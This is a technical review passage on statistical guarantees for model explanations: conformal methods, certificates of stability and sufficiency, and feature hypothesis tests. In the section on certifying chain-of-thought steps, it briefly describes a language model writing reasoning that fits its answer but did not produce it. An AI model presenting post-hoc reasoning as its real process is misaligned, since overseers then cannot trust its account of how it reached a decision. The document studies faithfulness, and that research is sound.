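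Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, calculate how much this search can cost. If the tester chooses from a fixed list of $m$ settings using $n$ independent calibration cases, the expected failure rate is at most $\alpha + D(m,n)$, where

$$D(m,n) = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m)}{2n}} + \frac{1}{2\sqrt{2n \ln(2m)}}.$$

If no setting passes, the rule uses the last setting on the list, so that setting must have a true failure rate of at most $\alpha$. Attributions meet this condition if the last setting keeps the whole image, which always preserves the prediction.

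With 100 thresholds and 1,000 calibration images, $D$ is 5.6 percentage points, so a rule that aims for 5% failures is guaranteed only to keep failures to 10.6%. To guarantee 5%, the tester would have to aim 5.6 points lower, which is below zero. A usable target requires about 1,270 images. With Imagenette's 2,924 images, $D$ is 3.3 points, so the tester would have to aim for 1.7% to guarantee 5%. With 10,000 images, $D$ falls to 1.8 points. The number of thresholds matters much less, since doubling it to 200 raises $D$ at 1,000 images only from 5.6 to 5.9 points.

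Aldirawi and colleagues also prove that, for this selection rule, an excess of order $\sqrt{\ln(m)/n}$ is unavoidable in the worst case. They obtain smaller corrections when the loss changes gradually with the setting, but the loss here is binary because a prediction either changes or doesn't. In their object-detection experiment on photographs, the uncorrected rule kept an average of 5.1 detections per image and the corrected rule kept 8.7. Replacing each loss with the worst one at any more inclusive setting, which is the counterpart of redefining $\sigma_i$, kept 12.6.

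A tester who only wants to check one threshold needs neither repair. After choosing the threshold, the tester can apply it to fresh images and count the failures, as in an accuracy test. For FastSHAP on Imagenette, a fidelity of 84.8% on 1,001 test images gives a 95% interval of about 82% to 87%. This calculation doesn't depend on how the classifier responds to extra pixels.

Even a repaired guarantee covers only sufficiency under one masking rule. Alkhatib and Lowry describe their regions as containing the features the model needs, but a region can be sufficient without containing every feature the model used, as with the spam filter that flags a message for either of two words.

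### Intervals around Shapley values

Conformal prediction is better justified when a correct answer exists but takes a lot of computation to find. In *Approximating Score-based Explanation Techniques Using Conformal Regression*, Alkhatib, Boström and colleagues (2023) train a model to approximate the scores of TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree-based models. They then take a quantile of the differences between the approximate and TreeSHAP scores for each feature on calibration cases. If an applicant's approximate score for income is 0.31 and the quantile is 0.04, the interval runs from 0.27 to 0.35. Intervals built this way should contain TreeSHAP's score for 95% of applicants.

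Across 30 datasets, the average width of these intervals was between 1% and 22% of the range of the TreeSHAP scores when the imitations were made of decision trees. With neural networks, it was between 3% of the range and 25 times the range. Intervals 25 times as wide as the range are valid but too wide to be useful. That average came from a dataset on customers who cancel a service. For the ten most important features in that dataset, the average was about 20% of the range, so less important features caused most of the excess.

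A 95% guarantee for each feature's interval is weaker than a 95% guarantee for the whole explanation. With ten features, it ensures only that all ten intervals are right at least half of the time. *Estimating Quality of Approximated Shapley Values Using Conformal Prediction* (Alkhatib, Boström and Johansson, 2024) addresses this by putting a single interval on the overall similarity between an approximate explanation and the exact Shapley values.

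These guarantees bound the error in computing Shapley values. They are sound because the exact Shapley values serve as the labels, but they don't show whether those values describe how the model produces its predictions.

Other papers combine conformal prediction with Shapley values for different purposes. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (2023) bounds where a feature's Shapley value will fall for a new case, using the spread of its Shapley values in held-out data. This interval describes how much explanations vary across the population, not whether any of them is right. *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (2025) instead uses Shapley values to divide the width of a conformal prediction interval among the features. This can show which features make a prediction uncertain.

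In *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals*, Chandy, Johnson and colleagues (2026) aim for intervals that adapt to each input, because average coverage can be misleading for an individual case. Their lower bound on coverage includes a correction term, so it isn't an exact guarantee for every input. They also score whole data types, such as images or text, by how much each reduces the prediction error, and they train a separate model for every combination of data types. A high score therefore shows that a data type is useful for predicting the outcome, but not how much a particular model relied on it.

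### Certifying the steps of a chain-of-thought

Conformal methods can also select part of a chain-of-thought. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a boy with 30 fire, 20 grass and 40 water cards, who loses 8 water cards and buys 14 grass cards. A language model has to find the chance that a random card is a water card. It correctly states that he started with 90 cards and has 32 water cards left. It then adds 14 to 90 to get a total of 104, without subtracting the 8 lost cards, and answers 31%. The correct answer is 32 out of 96, or 33%.

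Their method, CROP, uses a separate scoring model, usually one trained to grade reasoning steps, to give each step of such a text a risk score. CROP then keeps the longest opening run of steps in which no score exceeds a threshold $\lambda$. In the example, the threshold was 0.156 and the faulty addition scored 0.473, so CROP kept the first two steps. Another model continued from there and reached 33%.

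To calibrate the threshold, Cheung and colleagues use reasoning texts in which people, programs or other models have marked each step as right or wrong. A text counts as a failure if its kept passage contains a step marked wrong. They choose the largest threshold at which the number of failures, plus one, is at most $\alpha(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of calibration texts. If a new text is exchangeable with the calibration texts, the chance that its kept passage contains a step that would be marked wrong is at most $\alpha$.

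The problem with the image regions cannot arise here, because raising the threshold can only lengthen the passage, and any error already in it stays there. The loss therefore never falls as the threshold rises, and the guarantee needs no correction for the search. The guarantee still holds only on average over texts. It holds even with random risk scores, though the passages would then usually be very short. With a 5% target and good risk scores, CROP kept 97.2% of the steps in arithmetic problems and 81.6% in school word problems.

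The guarantee concerns whether the steps are correct according to the annotations. Cheung and colleagues write that CROP does not certify causal faithfulness, that is, whether the written steps led to the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes how a model may answer directly from the prompt and write a chain-of-thought that fits the answer but has no influence on it. CROP can certify all of that chain-of-thought if every step in it is correct.

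*Quantifying and Understanding Uncertainty in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) builds conformal sets of possible answers together with their reasoning, then searches for training examples, and steps within them, that are sufficient for the set to cover the correct answer. This can help explain where the coverage comes from, but it doesn't test whether a model's written steps caused its answer.

One of CROP's experiments does bear on causal influence, though not on the model that wrote the text. Cheung and colleagues gave the kept passages to other models that had to repair wrong answers. Compared with seeing only the question, these models were right 5.7 percentage points more often when the passage stopped before the first marked error, and 20.1 points less often when it included a marked error. The text evidently affected the repair models' answers, but the experiment didn't test whether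 the original model's answer depended on its own text.

Correctness and faithfulness can also conflict. In the card problem, CROP removes the step that gives a total of 104 because it is wrong, but that step is the most informative about why the model answered 31%, since 32 divided by 104 is 30.8%.

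## Certificates that an explanation is stable or sufficient

A conformal guarantee holds on average over many explanations, so a rejected applicant can't tell whether their own explanation is one of the failures. A certificate gives a guarantee for a single explanation. The strictest certificates are mathematical proofs, which involve no sampling and allow no exceptions.

### Proving that the named features are enough

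A formal explanation, also called an abductive explanation, is a set of features that fixes the prediction however the other features vary within a stated region. For an input $x$ and a region $\Omega(x)$ around it, the set $S$ is a formal explanation if

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \in \Omega(x) \text{ that has the same values as } x \text{ on } S.$$

This kind of sufficiency allows no exceptions, whereas an anchor only has to hold for most altered inputs. The region can be the whole input space, but for neural networks it is usually a small box around the input. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) lets each pixel of a handwritten digit change by at most 0.05 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

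To find such a set, researchers use a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no input in the region changes the prediction. The search starts with all features fixed, which is trivially a formal explanation, then frees one feature at a time and runs the verifier. If the proof succeeds, the feature stays free. Otherwise, the search fixes it again. Once the search has tried every feature, the set is minimal, meaning that removing any feature from it would break the guarantee.

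The result depends on the order of the search. Boumazouza and colleagues give an example with three features in which the first alone is a minimal explanation, and so are the second and third together. Two valid proofs about the same prediction can therefore involve entirely different features.

The search is also slow because it needs a proof for every feature. Testing features separately and then freeing all those that passed wouldn't be safe. In the spam filter that flags "prize" or "lottery", either word can vary alone without changing the prediction, but varying both can change it. FAME instead calculates an upper limit on how far each rival category's score could rise above the predicted category's score, by adding up a worst-case contribution from each free feature. If the limit is zero or less for every rival, the whole batch is safe to free. FAME then recalculates the limits and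 looks for more features to free. Because the limits assume the worst case, FAME never frees a feature wrongly, but it may keep some that don't matter.

Boumazouza and colleagues compared it with VeriX+, an earlier method that uses an exact verifier. These are average results per explanation:

| Network | VeriX+: features | VeriX+: seconds | FAME: features | FAME: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 | 225 | 8.8 |
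| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 | 122 | 5.6 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 | 333 | 5.3 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 | 322 | 7.4 |

These networks are tiny; the fully connected digit network has two hidden layers of ten units and about 8,000 parameters. The exact method ran out of time or memory on a somewhat larger network with five convolutional layers, used for small colour photographs. FAME's main search took about 32 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor, and the explanations kept about 550 to 780 of the 1,024 pixels, depending on the configuration.

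A formal explanation proves that the original model's prediction stays the same if the features in the explanation are fixed and the others vary only within a set region. The proof has no sampling error, but it applies only within that region. For example, fixing 225 of a digit's 784 pixels guarantees the prediction only while each of the other pixels changes by at most 0.05. The prediction might still change if those pixels went blank. If no change within that limit to any of the 784 pixels affects the prediction, the empty set is a valid formal explanation, even though the network must have used some pixels to recognise the digit. Boumazouza and colleagues left such images out of their averages.

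### Why the smallest explanation is hard to find

People prefer short explanations, but a minimal set is not always the smallest. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reviews how hard each is to compute. For a decision tree, an algorithm can find a minimal set quickly, but finding the smallest is NP-hard, so every known algorithm can take impractically long on large trees. For neural networks, finding the smallest set is in a class of problems that computer scientists believe is harder still ($\Sigma_2^p$), because the search covers all sets of features and, for each set, all ways of varying the other features.

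Strict guarantees also tend to produce long explanations. In an example from Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), a strict explanation of a loan approval lists six conditions, including citizenship and the age of the account. Two conditions, on income and debt-to-income ratio, are enough if the bank accepts that 2% of the applicants who meet them get a different decision. This shorter explanation is probabilistic. Like an anchor, it only has to preserve the prediction with a chosen probability, here 98%.

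The relaxed version is harder to compute, because fixing another feature can lower the probability. Suppose a fraud filter flags a card payment when either the card or the customer's phone is abroad, but not both. Each is abroad in 10% of cases, independently of the other. We want to explain why the filter let through a payment with both abroad, using a target probability of 80%. With neither feature fixed, the probability that the filter lets a payment through is already 82%. Fixing only the card's location lowers it to 10%, and fixing both locations raises it to 100%. A search that starts with both features and tries removing one at a time will keep both, because removing either lowers the probability to 10%, even though the empty set meets the target.

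According to Bassan and colleagues, finding even a minimal probabilistic explanation is NP-hard for decision trees. Finding the smallest one for a neural network is even harder, because checking a candidate requires counting how many inputs keep the prediction. Approximation is also hard in the worst case. Koriche and colleagues cite proofs that, for both trees and neural networks, it is NP-hard to guarantee a set much closer in size to the smallest than the full list of features is.

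Bassan and colleagues prove that the problem is easier when the probability is averaged over all inputs. Fixing more features never lowers this average, which in the fraud example rises from 70% with no feature to 82% with one and 100% with both. An algorithm can therefore find a minimal set of features for a whole dataset in reasonable time, even for a neural network. But that set describes the model's general behaviour and doesn't give the reasons for one decision.

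### Stability when more of the input is revealed

These hardness results concern the search for a set of features. If an attribution method has already chosen the set, a tester can estimate by sampling how reliable it is. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) does this by estimating how often the prediction stays the same when more of the input is revealed. In one example, an image classifier given only the patches that LIME selected from a photograph predicts "loggerhead sea turtle", but when three more patches are revealed, it predicts "coral reef".

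Let $\alpha$ be the set of selected features and $x \odot \alpha$ the input with all other features set to zero. The explanation is hard stable with radius $r$ if revealing up to $r$ more features never changes the prediction. Checking every case soon becomes infeasible as $r$ grows. With 49 of 196 patches selected, there are about $10^{15}$ ways to reveal up to ten of the others.

Soft stability replaces the yes-or-no question with a rate. If $\Delta_r(\alpha)$ contains every set that adds at most $r$ features to $\alpha$, the stability rate is

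$$\tau_r = \Pr_{\alpha' \sim \Delta_r(\alpha)}\big[f(x \odot \alpha') \text{ and } f(x \odot \alpha) \text{ give the same prediction}\big],$$

with every set equally likely. To estimate it, the tester first draws the number of features to reveal, giving each number a probability proportional to how many sets have that size. Most draws therefore reveal close to $r$ features. The tester then picks that many hidden features at random, reveals them, runs the model and records whether the prediction stayed the same. The share of $N$ draws that kept the prediction is within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

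$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both 0.1, this is 149.8, so 150 draws are enough. For an error of 0.05 with 95% confidence, the tester needs 738 draws. The formula is Langford's cruder one for a classifier's error rate, solved for the sample size. The number of draws doesn't depend on the model or the number of features, because each draw has only two outcomes.

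If every draw keeps the prediction, 22 draws are enough to conclude with 90% confidence that at most 10% of the possible additions would change it. Jin and colleagues describe this as certifying hard stability, but the guarantee is weaker, because hard stability requires that no possible addition would change the prediction. If $r = 1$ and exactly one of the 147 hidden patches would change the prediction, the explanation is not hard stable, but 150 draws would miss that patch 36% of the time.

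Jin and colleagues explained predictions for 2,000 photographs and 10,653 tweets, keeping the top quarter of the patches or word fragments in each. On the photographs, LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than integrated gradients and another gradient-based method, and all four beat random selection. On the tweets, the methods' stability rates were hard to distinguish. Jin and colleagues caution that the results depend on the masking rule and the share of features kept.

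Another gap in the definition is that it compares masked inputs only with each other, so an explanation can be stable even if the selected features don't reproduce the model's original prediction. For example, if a classifier labels every mostly blank image "jellyfish", an explanation that selects a few background patches from a turtle photograph could have a stability rate near 100%. A tester should therefore also check that the selected features alone produce the prediction "turtle".

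### Smoothing the model

An earlier method guarantees hard stability by changing the model. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, run the classifier on many copies of the input, each of which keeps every feature with probability $\lambda$ and sets the others to zero. The smoothed model's output is the average over these copies. Revealing one more feature affects only the copies that keep it, a share $\lambda$, so it changes the probability of any category by at most $\lambda$. The gap between the two most probable categories, $p_1 - p_2$, therefore shrinks by at most $2\lambda$, and the prediction is safe up to a radius of

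$$r = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{2\lambda}.$$

If the smoothed model gives "turtle" 80% and "coral reef" 20%, and $\lambda$ is 0.25, the radius is 1.2, which covers one added feature. The gap between the two probabilities can't exceed 1, so with this $\lambda$ the radius is never more than 2. The radius can cover one added feature only if $\lambda$ is 0.5 or lower.

This method, MuS, guarantees that no addition up to the radius will change the prediction. With a suitable choice of copies, 64 runs of the classifier give the exact average, so there is no sampling error. But the guarantee is very conservative. When Xue and colleagues searched for additions that would change the prediction, they often found none, even after revealing up to half of the input.

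In experiments by Jin and colleagues, sampled stability rates were still informative at radii where MuS gave no guarantee. The comparison favours sampling somewhat, because MuS counts an explanation as stable only if no addition changes the prediction, while the stability rate can be high even if some additions do. On the tweets, MuS was competitive at small radii, but only with $\lambda = 0.125$, which hides an average of seven eighths of the features in each copy.

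Such heavy smoothing reduces accuracy, and Xue and colleagues found the loss especially large for ResNet50, a widely used image network. Jin and colleagues report that mild smoothing, with $\lambda$ of at least 0.5, usually raises the stability rate with little loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell more gradually for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, probably because their training already involves random masking.

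They also prove that smoothing improves a lower bound on the stability rate. Smoothing multiplies the bound's distance from 100% by $\lambda$, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ a bound of 80% becomes 90%. But the proof assumes that the model's distance from its decision boundary stays the same, and smoothing can reduce that distance too. Suppose a classifier adds up a score for each visible patch and predicts "dog" when the total is positive. Averaging over masked copies halves every patch's score, but it also halves the total, so the predictions and their stability don't change. The evidence that mild smoothing helps therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

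A MuS certificate applies to the smoothed model, so if a bank makes decisions with the original model and explains the smoothed one, the certificate doesn't cover the model that made the decisions. The bank could use the smoothed model for decisions too, but that would lower accuracy and require running the classifier 64 times per applicant. The sampling method avoids this problem because it queries the original model, though on masked inputs.

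### Certified heatmaps

Other certificates concern the stability of the explanation itself. Tiny changes to an image can drastically alter its attribution map without changing the prediction. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) address this by adding random noise to 100 copies of the image, computing a map for each, and marking the top $K\%$ of pixels in each map as important. They certify a pixel as important if they can show with high confidence that it would be marked important in more than 75% of all possible noisy copies. They certify unimportant pixels in the same way and leave the rest undecided.

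The certificate covers any change to the image of size less than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau) = 0.15 \times 0.674 \approx 0.10,$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, $\tau$ is the 75% threshold and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares over all colour values. Spread evenly over a standard 224-by-224 image with values from 0 to 1, a change of 0.10 is less than a tenth of one brightness step on an ordinary screen. The certified map is a vote over maps of noisy images, so it may differ from the map that the attribution method produces for the original.

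Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods on five image classifiers, using 100 ImageNet images. They measured the share of pixels they could certify and how much the network's confidence fell when they deleted the important ones. They also arranged four images of different categories in a grid and checked whether the certified pixels lay in the correct image. The best methods overall were RISE, which hides random parts of the image, and LRP, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer.

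The plain gradient and a variant called guided backpropagation show why stability isn't enough. When computed at the last spatial layer of the smallest network, ResNet-18, both produced nearly the same grid-like pattern for every image, so its pixels had very high certification rates. But the certified pixels were no more likely than random ones to lie in the correct image, so they didn't show where the relevant object was. The maps still did well on the deletion test, because deleting the certified pixels sharply lowered the network's confidence. Anani and colleagues attribute this drop to the visual damage from cutting a grid out of the image.

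A constant heatmap, such as one that always highlights the centre, would be certifiable as stable at every pixel, for an input change of any size. But it would be the same for a trained and an untrained network, so it can't describe what either does. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that simply minimising an explanation's sensitivity leads to this kind of result. An explanation that selects the whole input is likewise trivially stable under added features, because there are none left to add.

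A change in the explanation also doesn't prove that it is unfaithful. Suppose a lending model relies on income for applicants under 25 and on debts for everyone else. If two applicants are nearly identical but one is just under 25 and the other just over, faithful explanations should name different features for them. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) treats faithfulness and robustness as separate properties and argues that the right balance depends on the task. Instability is more suspicious when the model itself is stable. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) proves that if an explanation is much more sensitive than the model, it must fit the model poorly somewhere near the input.

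### Certified circuits

Explanations can also describe the inside of a model. A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers believe is responsible for a particular behaviour, such as recognising crocodiles. They find it by running the network on a set of examples and keeping the components that matter most, but changing a few examples can change the circuit. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) apply randomized smoothing to the set of examples. They make 1,000 reduced versions of the set, deleting each example with probability $p$, and search for the circuit in each version. A component enters the certified circuit if they can show, with 99.9% confidence, that the search would select it in more than a share $\tau$ of all such versions.

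The certificate covers up to

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1.5 - \tau)}{\ln p} \right\rfloor$$

added, removed or replaced photographs. The formula comes from the fact that $r$ edited photographs are all absent from a reduced set with probability $p^r$. They can therefore change a component's share of the votes by at most $1 - p^r$, and the formula keeps that share at one half or above. With the standard settings for images, $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the radius is 1. In larger sets of examples, more aggressive deletion allowed radii of up to 59.

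The paper's theorem states that the certified circuit stays exactly the same, but the calculation supports only a weaker claim. Suppose a component has every vote until someone adds one unusual photograph, and the search excludes the component whenever that photograph is present. If the photograph appears in 40% of the reduced sets, the component's share of the vote falls to 60%. That is still a majority, but it is below the 95% threshold, so the component drops out of the certified circuit. The pixel certificates have the same weakness, since a small change to the image can turn a certified pixel into an undecided one.

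Anani and colleagues evaluated each circuit by switching off the rest of the network and measuring accuracy on images of the circuit's own category. On ImageNet, certified circuits reached 95% accuracy with 34% of a large image network's components, while ordinary circuits reached 83% with 70%. In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, certified circuits matched the accuracy of ordinary ones with up to 80% fewer connections.

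High accuracy on this test is weak evidence of faithfulness. The images for the crocodile circuit all show crocodiles, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100%. A faithful account of the network would also have to reproduce its mistakes. On ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, the full network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%, so the circuits must have given a different answer from the network on at least 87% of the images.

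Anani and colleagues contrast their method with that of Hadad, Katz and Bassan, who use a verifier to prove that a given circuit remains faithful under small changes to the input. The verifier-based method comes closer to certifying the explanation's content, but it needs exact verifiers, which limits it to small networks and simple image datasets.

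## Testing single features, and a proof of what attributions cannot show

A certificate covers an explanation as a whole, but a rejected applicant may only want to know whether one feature, such as their debts, mattered. Statisticians would treat this as a hypothesis test. They start from a null hypothesis, roughly that the feature made no difference, and reject it only if the evidence would be surprising under that hypothesis. *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2020) applies this idea to single predictions. Unlike LIME and SHAP, its method also limits the share of reported features that were included by mistake.

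### From a feature to a p-value

Burns and colleagues compare the actual output with the outputs the model gives when random draws replace the feature and everything else stays the same. The draws come from a distribution $Q$ that is meant to be uninformative. The null hypothesis is that the actual output tends to be no higher than the output after replacement. They don't use the null hypothesis that the output doesn't depend on the feature at all, because this is almost always false for a neural network, where nearly any change to the input alters the output at least slightly.

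The Interpretability Randomization Test (IRT) makes $K$ replacements, runs the model on each, and counts the outputs that are at least as high as the actual one. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{k : f(\tilde x^{(k)}) \ge f(x)\}}{K+1},$$

where $\tilde x^{(k)}$ is the input with the $k$-th replacement. Suppose a model gives an applicant a 40% probability of default. The tester replaces the applicant's debts 999 times, and the output is 40% or higher in only three cases. The p-value is then 4/1,000, or 0.004.

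The test relies on the same ranking argument as conformal prediction. If the applicant's debts had come from the same distribution as the replacements, the actual output would be equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 outputs. A p-value of 0.004 or lower would then occur at most 0.4% of the time, whatever the model.

A small p-value therefore means that the feature's actual value led to an unusually high output. A model can also use a feature whose p-value is large. Suppose the output depends only on an applicant's debts and rises with them, and the test replaces those debts with those of randomly chosen applicants. The p-value is then roughly the share of applicants whose debts are at least as high as this applicant's. At the 5% level, the test would find debts important only for the 5% of applicants with the highest debts, although debts determine every prediction.

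A large p-value is thus no evidence that the model ignored a feature. But if the model does ignore a feature, replacing it never changes the output. Every replacement then counts toward the p-value, which is exactly 1, so the test never selects that feature.

### Controlling the false discovery rate

Testing many features produces mistakes by chance. If all ten null hypotheses about an applicant were true, testing each at the 20% level would still select up to two features on average. Burns and colleagues therefore control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of selected features whose null hypothesis is true:

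$$\text{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{number of false discoveries}}{\max(\text{number of discoveries},\, 1)}\right].$$

The standard tool is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the $N$ p-values from smallest to largest and gives rank $i$ the limit $i\alpha/N$, where $\alpha$ is the target rate. This is an invented example with ten features and a target of 20%:

| Rank | Feature | p-value | Limit |
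|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | debts | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| 2 | income | 0.013 | 0.04 |
| 3 | missed payments | 0.065 | 0.06 |
| 4 | loan amount | 0.071 | 0.08 |
| 5 | years in job | 0.130 | 0.10 |
| 6 | savings | 0.180 | 0.12 |
| 7 | age | 0.340 | 0.14 |
| 8 | housing | 0.520 | 0.16 |
| 9 | other loans | 0.770 | 0.18 |
| 10 | postcode | 1.000 | 0.20 |

The procedure finds the last rank whose p-value is within its limit, here the fourth, and selects that feature and all those ranked above it. This includes missed payments, even though its p-value exceeds its own limit. Without the correction, six features would have passed at the 20% level.

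The 20% is an average over many repetitions, so all four features on this applicant's list could be wrong. The guarantee also requires the tests to be independent or to depend on each other only in certain positive ways. A stricter version, the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, allows any dependence. For ten features it divides each limit by about 2.93, which would leave only debts and income on the list.

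### A cheaper test with a weaker guarantee

When the replacements come from a large image or language model, thousands of draws per feature take too long. The One-Shot Feature Test (OSFT) makes do with one. For each feature it records the difference between the actual output and the output after replacement, $z_i = f(x) - f(\tilde x^{(i)})$. If the null hypothesis holds because the feature's value came from $Q$, a difference of +0.3 is as likely as one of −0.3. The number of large negative differences therefore indicates how many of the large positive ones are due to chance. The test selects every feature with $z_i \ge z$, using the smallest cut-off $z$ for which

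$$\frac{1 + \#\{i : z_i \le -z\}}{\#\{i : z_i \ge z\}} \le \alpha.$$

If 20 differences are at least 0.3 and three are −0.3 or lower, the ratio is (1 + 3)/20, which just meets a 20% target. Even with no negative differences, the test needs five positive ones to reach 20%, so it can't single out one feature, and testers have to pool features or inputs.

The proof assumes that the differences are independent, but differences within one image generally aren't, because they all involve the same original output. For pooled images with up to $N$ tested patches each, Burns and colleagues prove only that the false discovery rate is at most $N\alpha$. Their main image experiment tested 222 patches from 50 images, so at least one image had five or more. With a 20% target, the proven limit is at least 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The evidence that the test controls errors in practice comes from simulations.

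### What the experiments found

For the simulations, Burns and colleagues drew 30% of the feature values from a distribution centred at 4 and the rest from the replacement distribution. One model was a neural network that had learned to add up the absolute values of 25 features. The other had 100 features in pairs, and a pair affected the output only if both its values were at least 3 in size. These are results for the one-sided tests with a 20% target, where power is the share of truly important features that the test selected:

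| Features | Model | IRT: false discoveries | IRT: power | OSFT: false discoveries | OSFT: power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Pairs | 0.2% | 39.3% | 0.6% | 83.6% |
| Independent | Neural network | 13.9% | 97.9% | 21.2% | 96.2% |
| Correlated | Pairs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.3% | 2.5% |
| Correlated | Neural network | 12.9% | 71.6% | 14.2% | 61.1% |

The false discovery rate exceeded the target only once, and only slightly. At equal false discovery rates, the tests usually found more of the important features than LIME, SHAP and the other methods compared. Part of the IRT's weakness on pairs probably comes from using only 100 replacements. The smallest possible p-value is then 1/101, so with 100 features the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can't select fewer than five.

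In these figures, a feature counts as unimportant if its value came from the replacement distribution. About 70% of the features counted as unimportant, even though the neural network used all 25 for every prediction. The table therefore measures how well the tests find unusual values rather than the features a model uses.

On photographs, the OSFT selected 72 of the 222 patches. In a photograph of two impalas, LIME highlighted the left one and the OSFT the right one. Replacing the right impala with background sharply lowered the classifier's probability for "impala", while replacing the left one hardly changed it. But small details affected the results. When the researchers shifted automatically chosen patches by one pixel diagonally, two versions of the experiment shared on average only about 75% of the patches that either had selected.

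They also used the OSFT to test 95,518 words in 1,000 film reviews, with a 15% target, and it selected about 4% of them. It often selected words such as "terrible" and "pleased", which makes the selection plausible but doesn't show that it is faithful.

### The choice of replacements

A photograph of an airship shows how much the OSFT's results depend on $Q$. The classifier gave "airship" a probability of 97%. When an image generator replaced the airship with background, the probability fell to 5%. When the generator replaced a patch of empty sky with something unrealistic, the probability fell to 81%. The OSFT selected both patches. Selecting the sky patch was a validity error, not a statistical accident, because the replacement did change the output but was a poor stand-in for sky.

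Perfectly realistic replacements create a different problem. If $Q$ matches how the feature varies given the other features, then for a randomly chosen input the real value is another draw from $Q$. The null hypothesis is then true for every feature, and any discovery is false, however heavily the model relies on the feature. The replacements therefore have to look real while containing less evidence for the prediction than the real values. Replacing an animal with background meets both conditions, but it is much less clear what replacement would do so for an applicant's debts.

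*The Holdout Randomization Test* (Tansey, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) instead tests whether a feature helps to predict the true outcome, given the other features. The replacement values must therefore follow the feature's real distribution, and errors in estimating that distribution can produce too many false discoveries. Tansey and colleagues cite a proof that no test of this kind can work without some assumption about the data. They also warn against reading the result as an explanation of the model. A poor model may rely on a feature that is useless for predicting the outcome, and a faithful explanation should then name that feature.

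Burns and colleagues define importance relative to $Q$, so they don't need to estimate the real distribution. Two testers who choose different replacements are therefore testing different hypotheses, and both can be right even when their lists of important features conflict.

### What a Shapley value implies about the null hypothesis

SHAP also replaces features with random draws, so its scores should have some connection to these tests. Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues (2022) derive this connection in *SHAP-XRT* for models whose output lies between 0 and 1. They define a separate null hypothesis for each feature $j$ and each set $C$ of other features. Under this hypothesis, the output has the same distribution whether the tester fixes only the features in $C$ or also fixes feature $j$, drawing the remaining features at random in both cases. The IRT is the special case in which $C$ contains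 every other feature.

The Shapley value is a weighted average of feature $j$'s contributions to all these sets. If $\gamma$ is the average change in output when feature $j$ joins the set $C$, the expected p-value of the corresponding test is at most about $1 - \gamma$ when there are many draws. The global null hypothesis is that feature $j$ makes no difference for any set. Its expected p-value is at most about

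$$2(1 - \phi_j),$$

where $\phi_j$ is the Shapley value. A value of 0.99 guarantees an expected p-value of at most 0.02, which is good evidence that the feature made a difference. For a guarantee of 0.05, the Shapley value has to be at least 0.975.

Few Shapley values are that large. Teneggi and colleagues imagine a patient for whom weight has the largest Shapley value of four features, 0.35. The limit for weight is then 1.3, which is useless because no p-value exceeds 1. They also tested a classifier that detects malaria-infected cells in blood images, using the four quarters of each image as features. When one quarter contained the only infected cell, its Shapley value was about 1 and all eight of its tests rejected the null hypothesis. In another image, two quarters contained infected cells, and each had a Shapley value of about 0.5. The limit was then about 1, so the Shapley value alone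 was not enough to reject the global null hypothesis, even though that hypothesis was clearly false. When the sets were tested separately, half of the tests for one of these two quarters rejected the null hypothesis. Those were the tests in which the other infected quarter was hidden.

A small Shapley value doesn't imply that the null hypothesis is true either, because contributions can cancel out. Suppose a model has two independent yes-or-no features, each "yes" half of the time. Its output is 0.6 for yes/yes, 0.3 for no/yes, 0 for yes/no and 0.9 for no/no. At yes/yes, fixing the first feature lowers the expected output by 0.15 when the second is unknown and raises it by 0.15 when the second is fixed. The first feature's Shapley value is therefore zero, yet switching it to "no" would halve the output. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives further examples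 of relevant features with SHAP scores of zero.

Large negative values need care because the test is one-sided and detects only features that raise the output. Teneggi and colleagues prove that the test can't be expected to reject the null hypothesis for a feature with a large negative value. Such a feature lowers the output, so their conclusion that it does not contribute to the output's distribution is too strong. Running the same test on one minus the output can detect this effect.

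### The impossibility theorem

These results concern whether a feature made a difference, but people often want to know what would happen if it changed. Consumer protection rules require companies to explain automated decisions, partly in the belief that explanations help people contest or improve the outcome. Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues note that many companies comply by sending people a list of the features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores, and show that such lists can undermine consumers instead.

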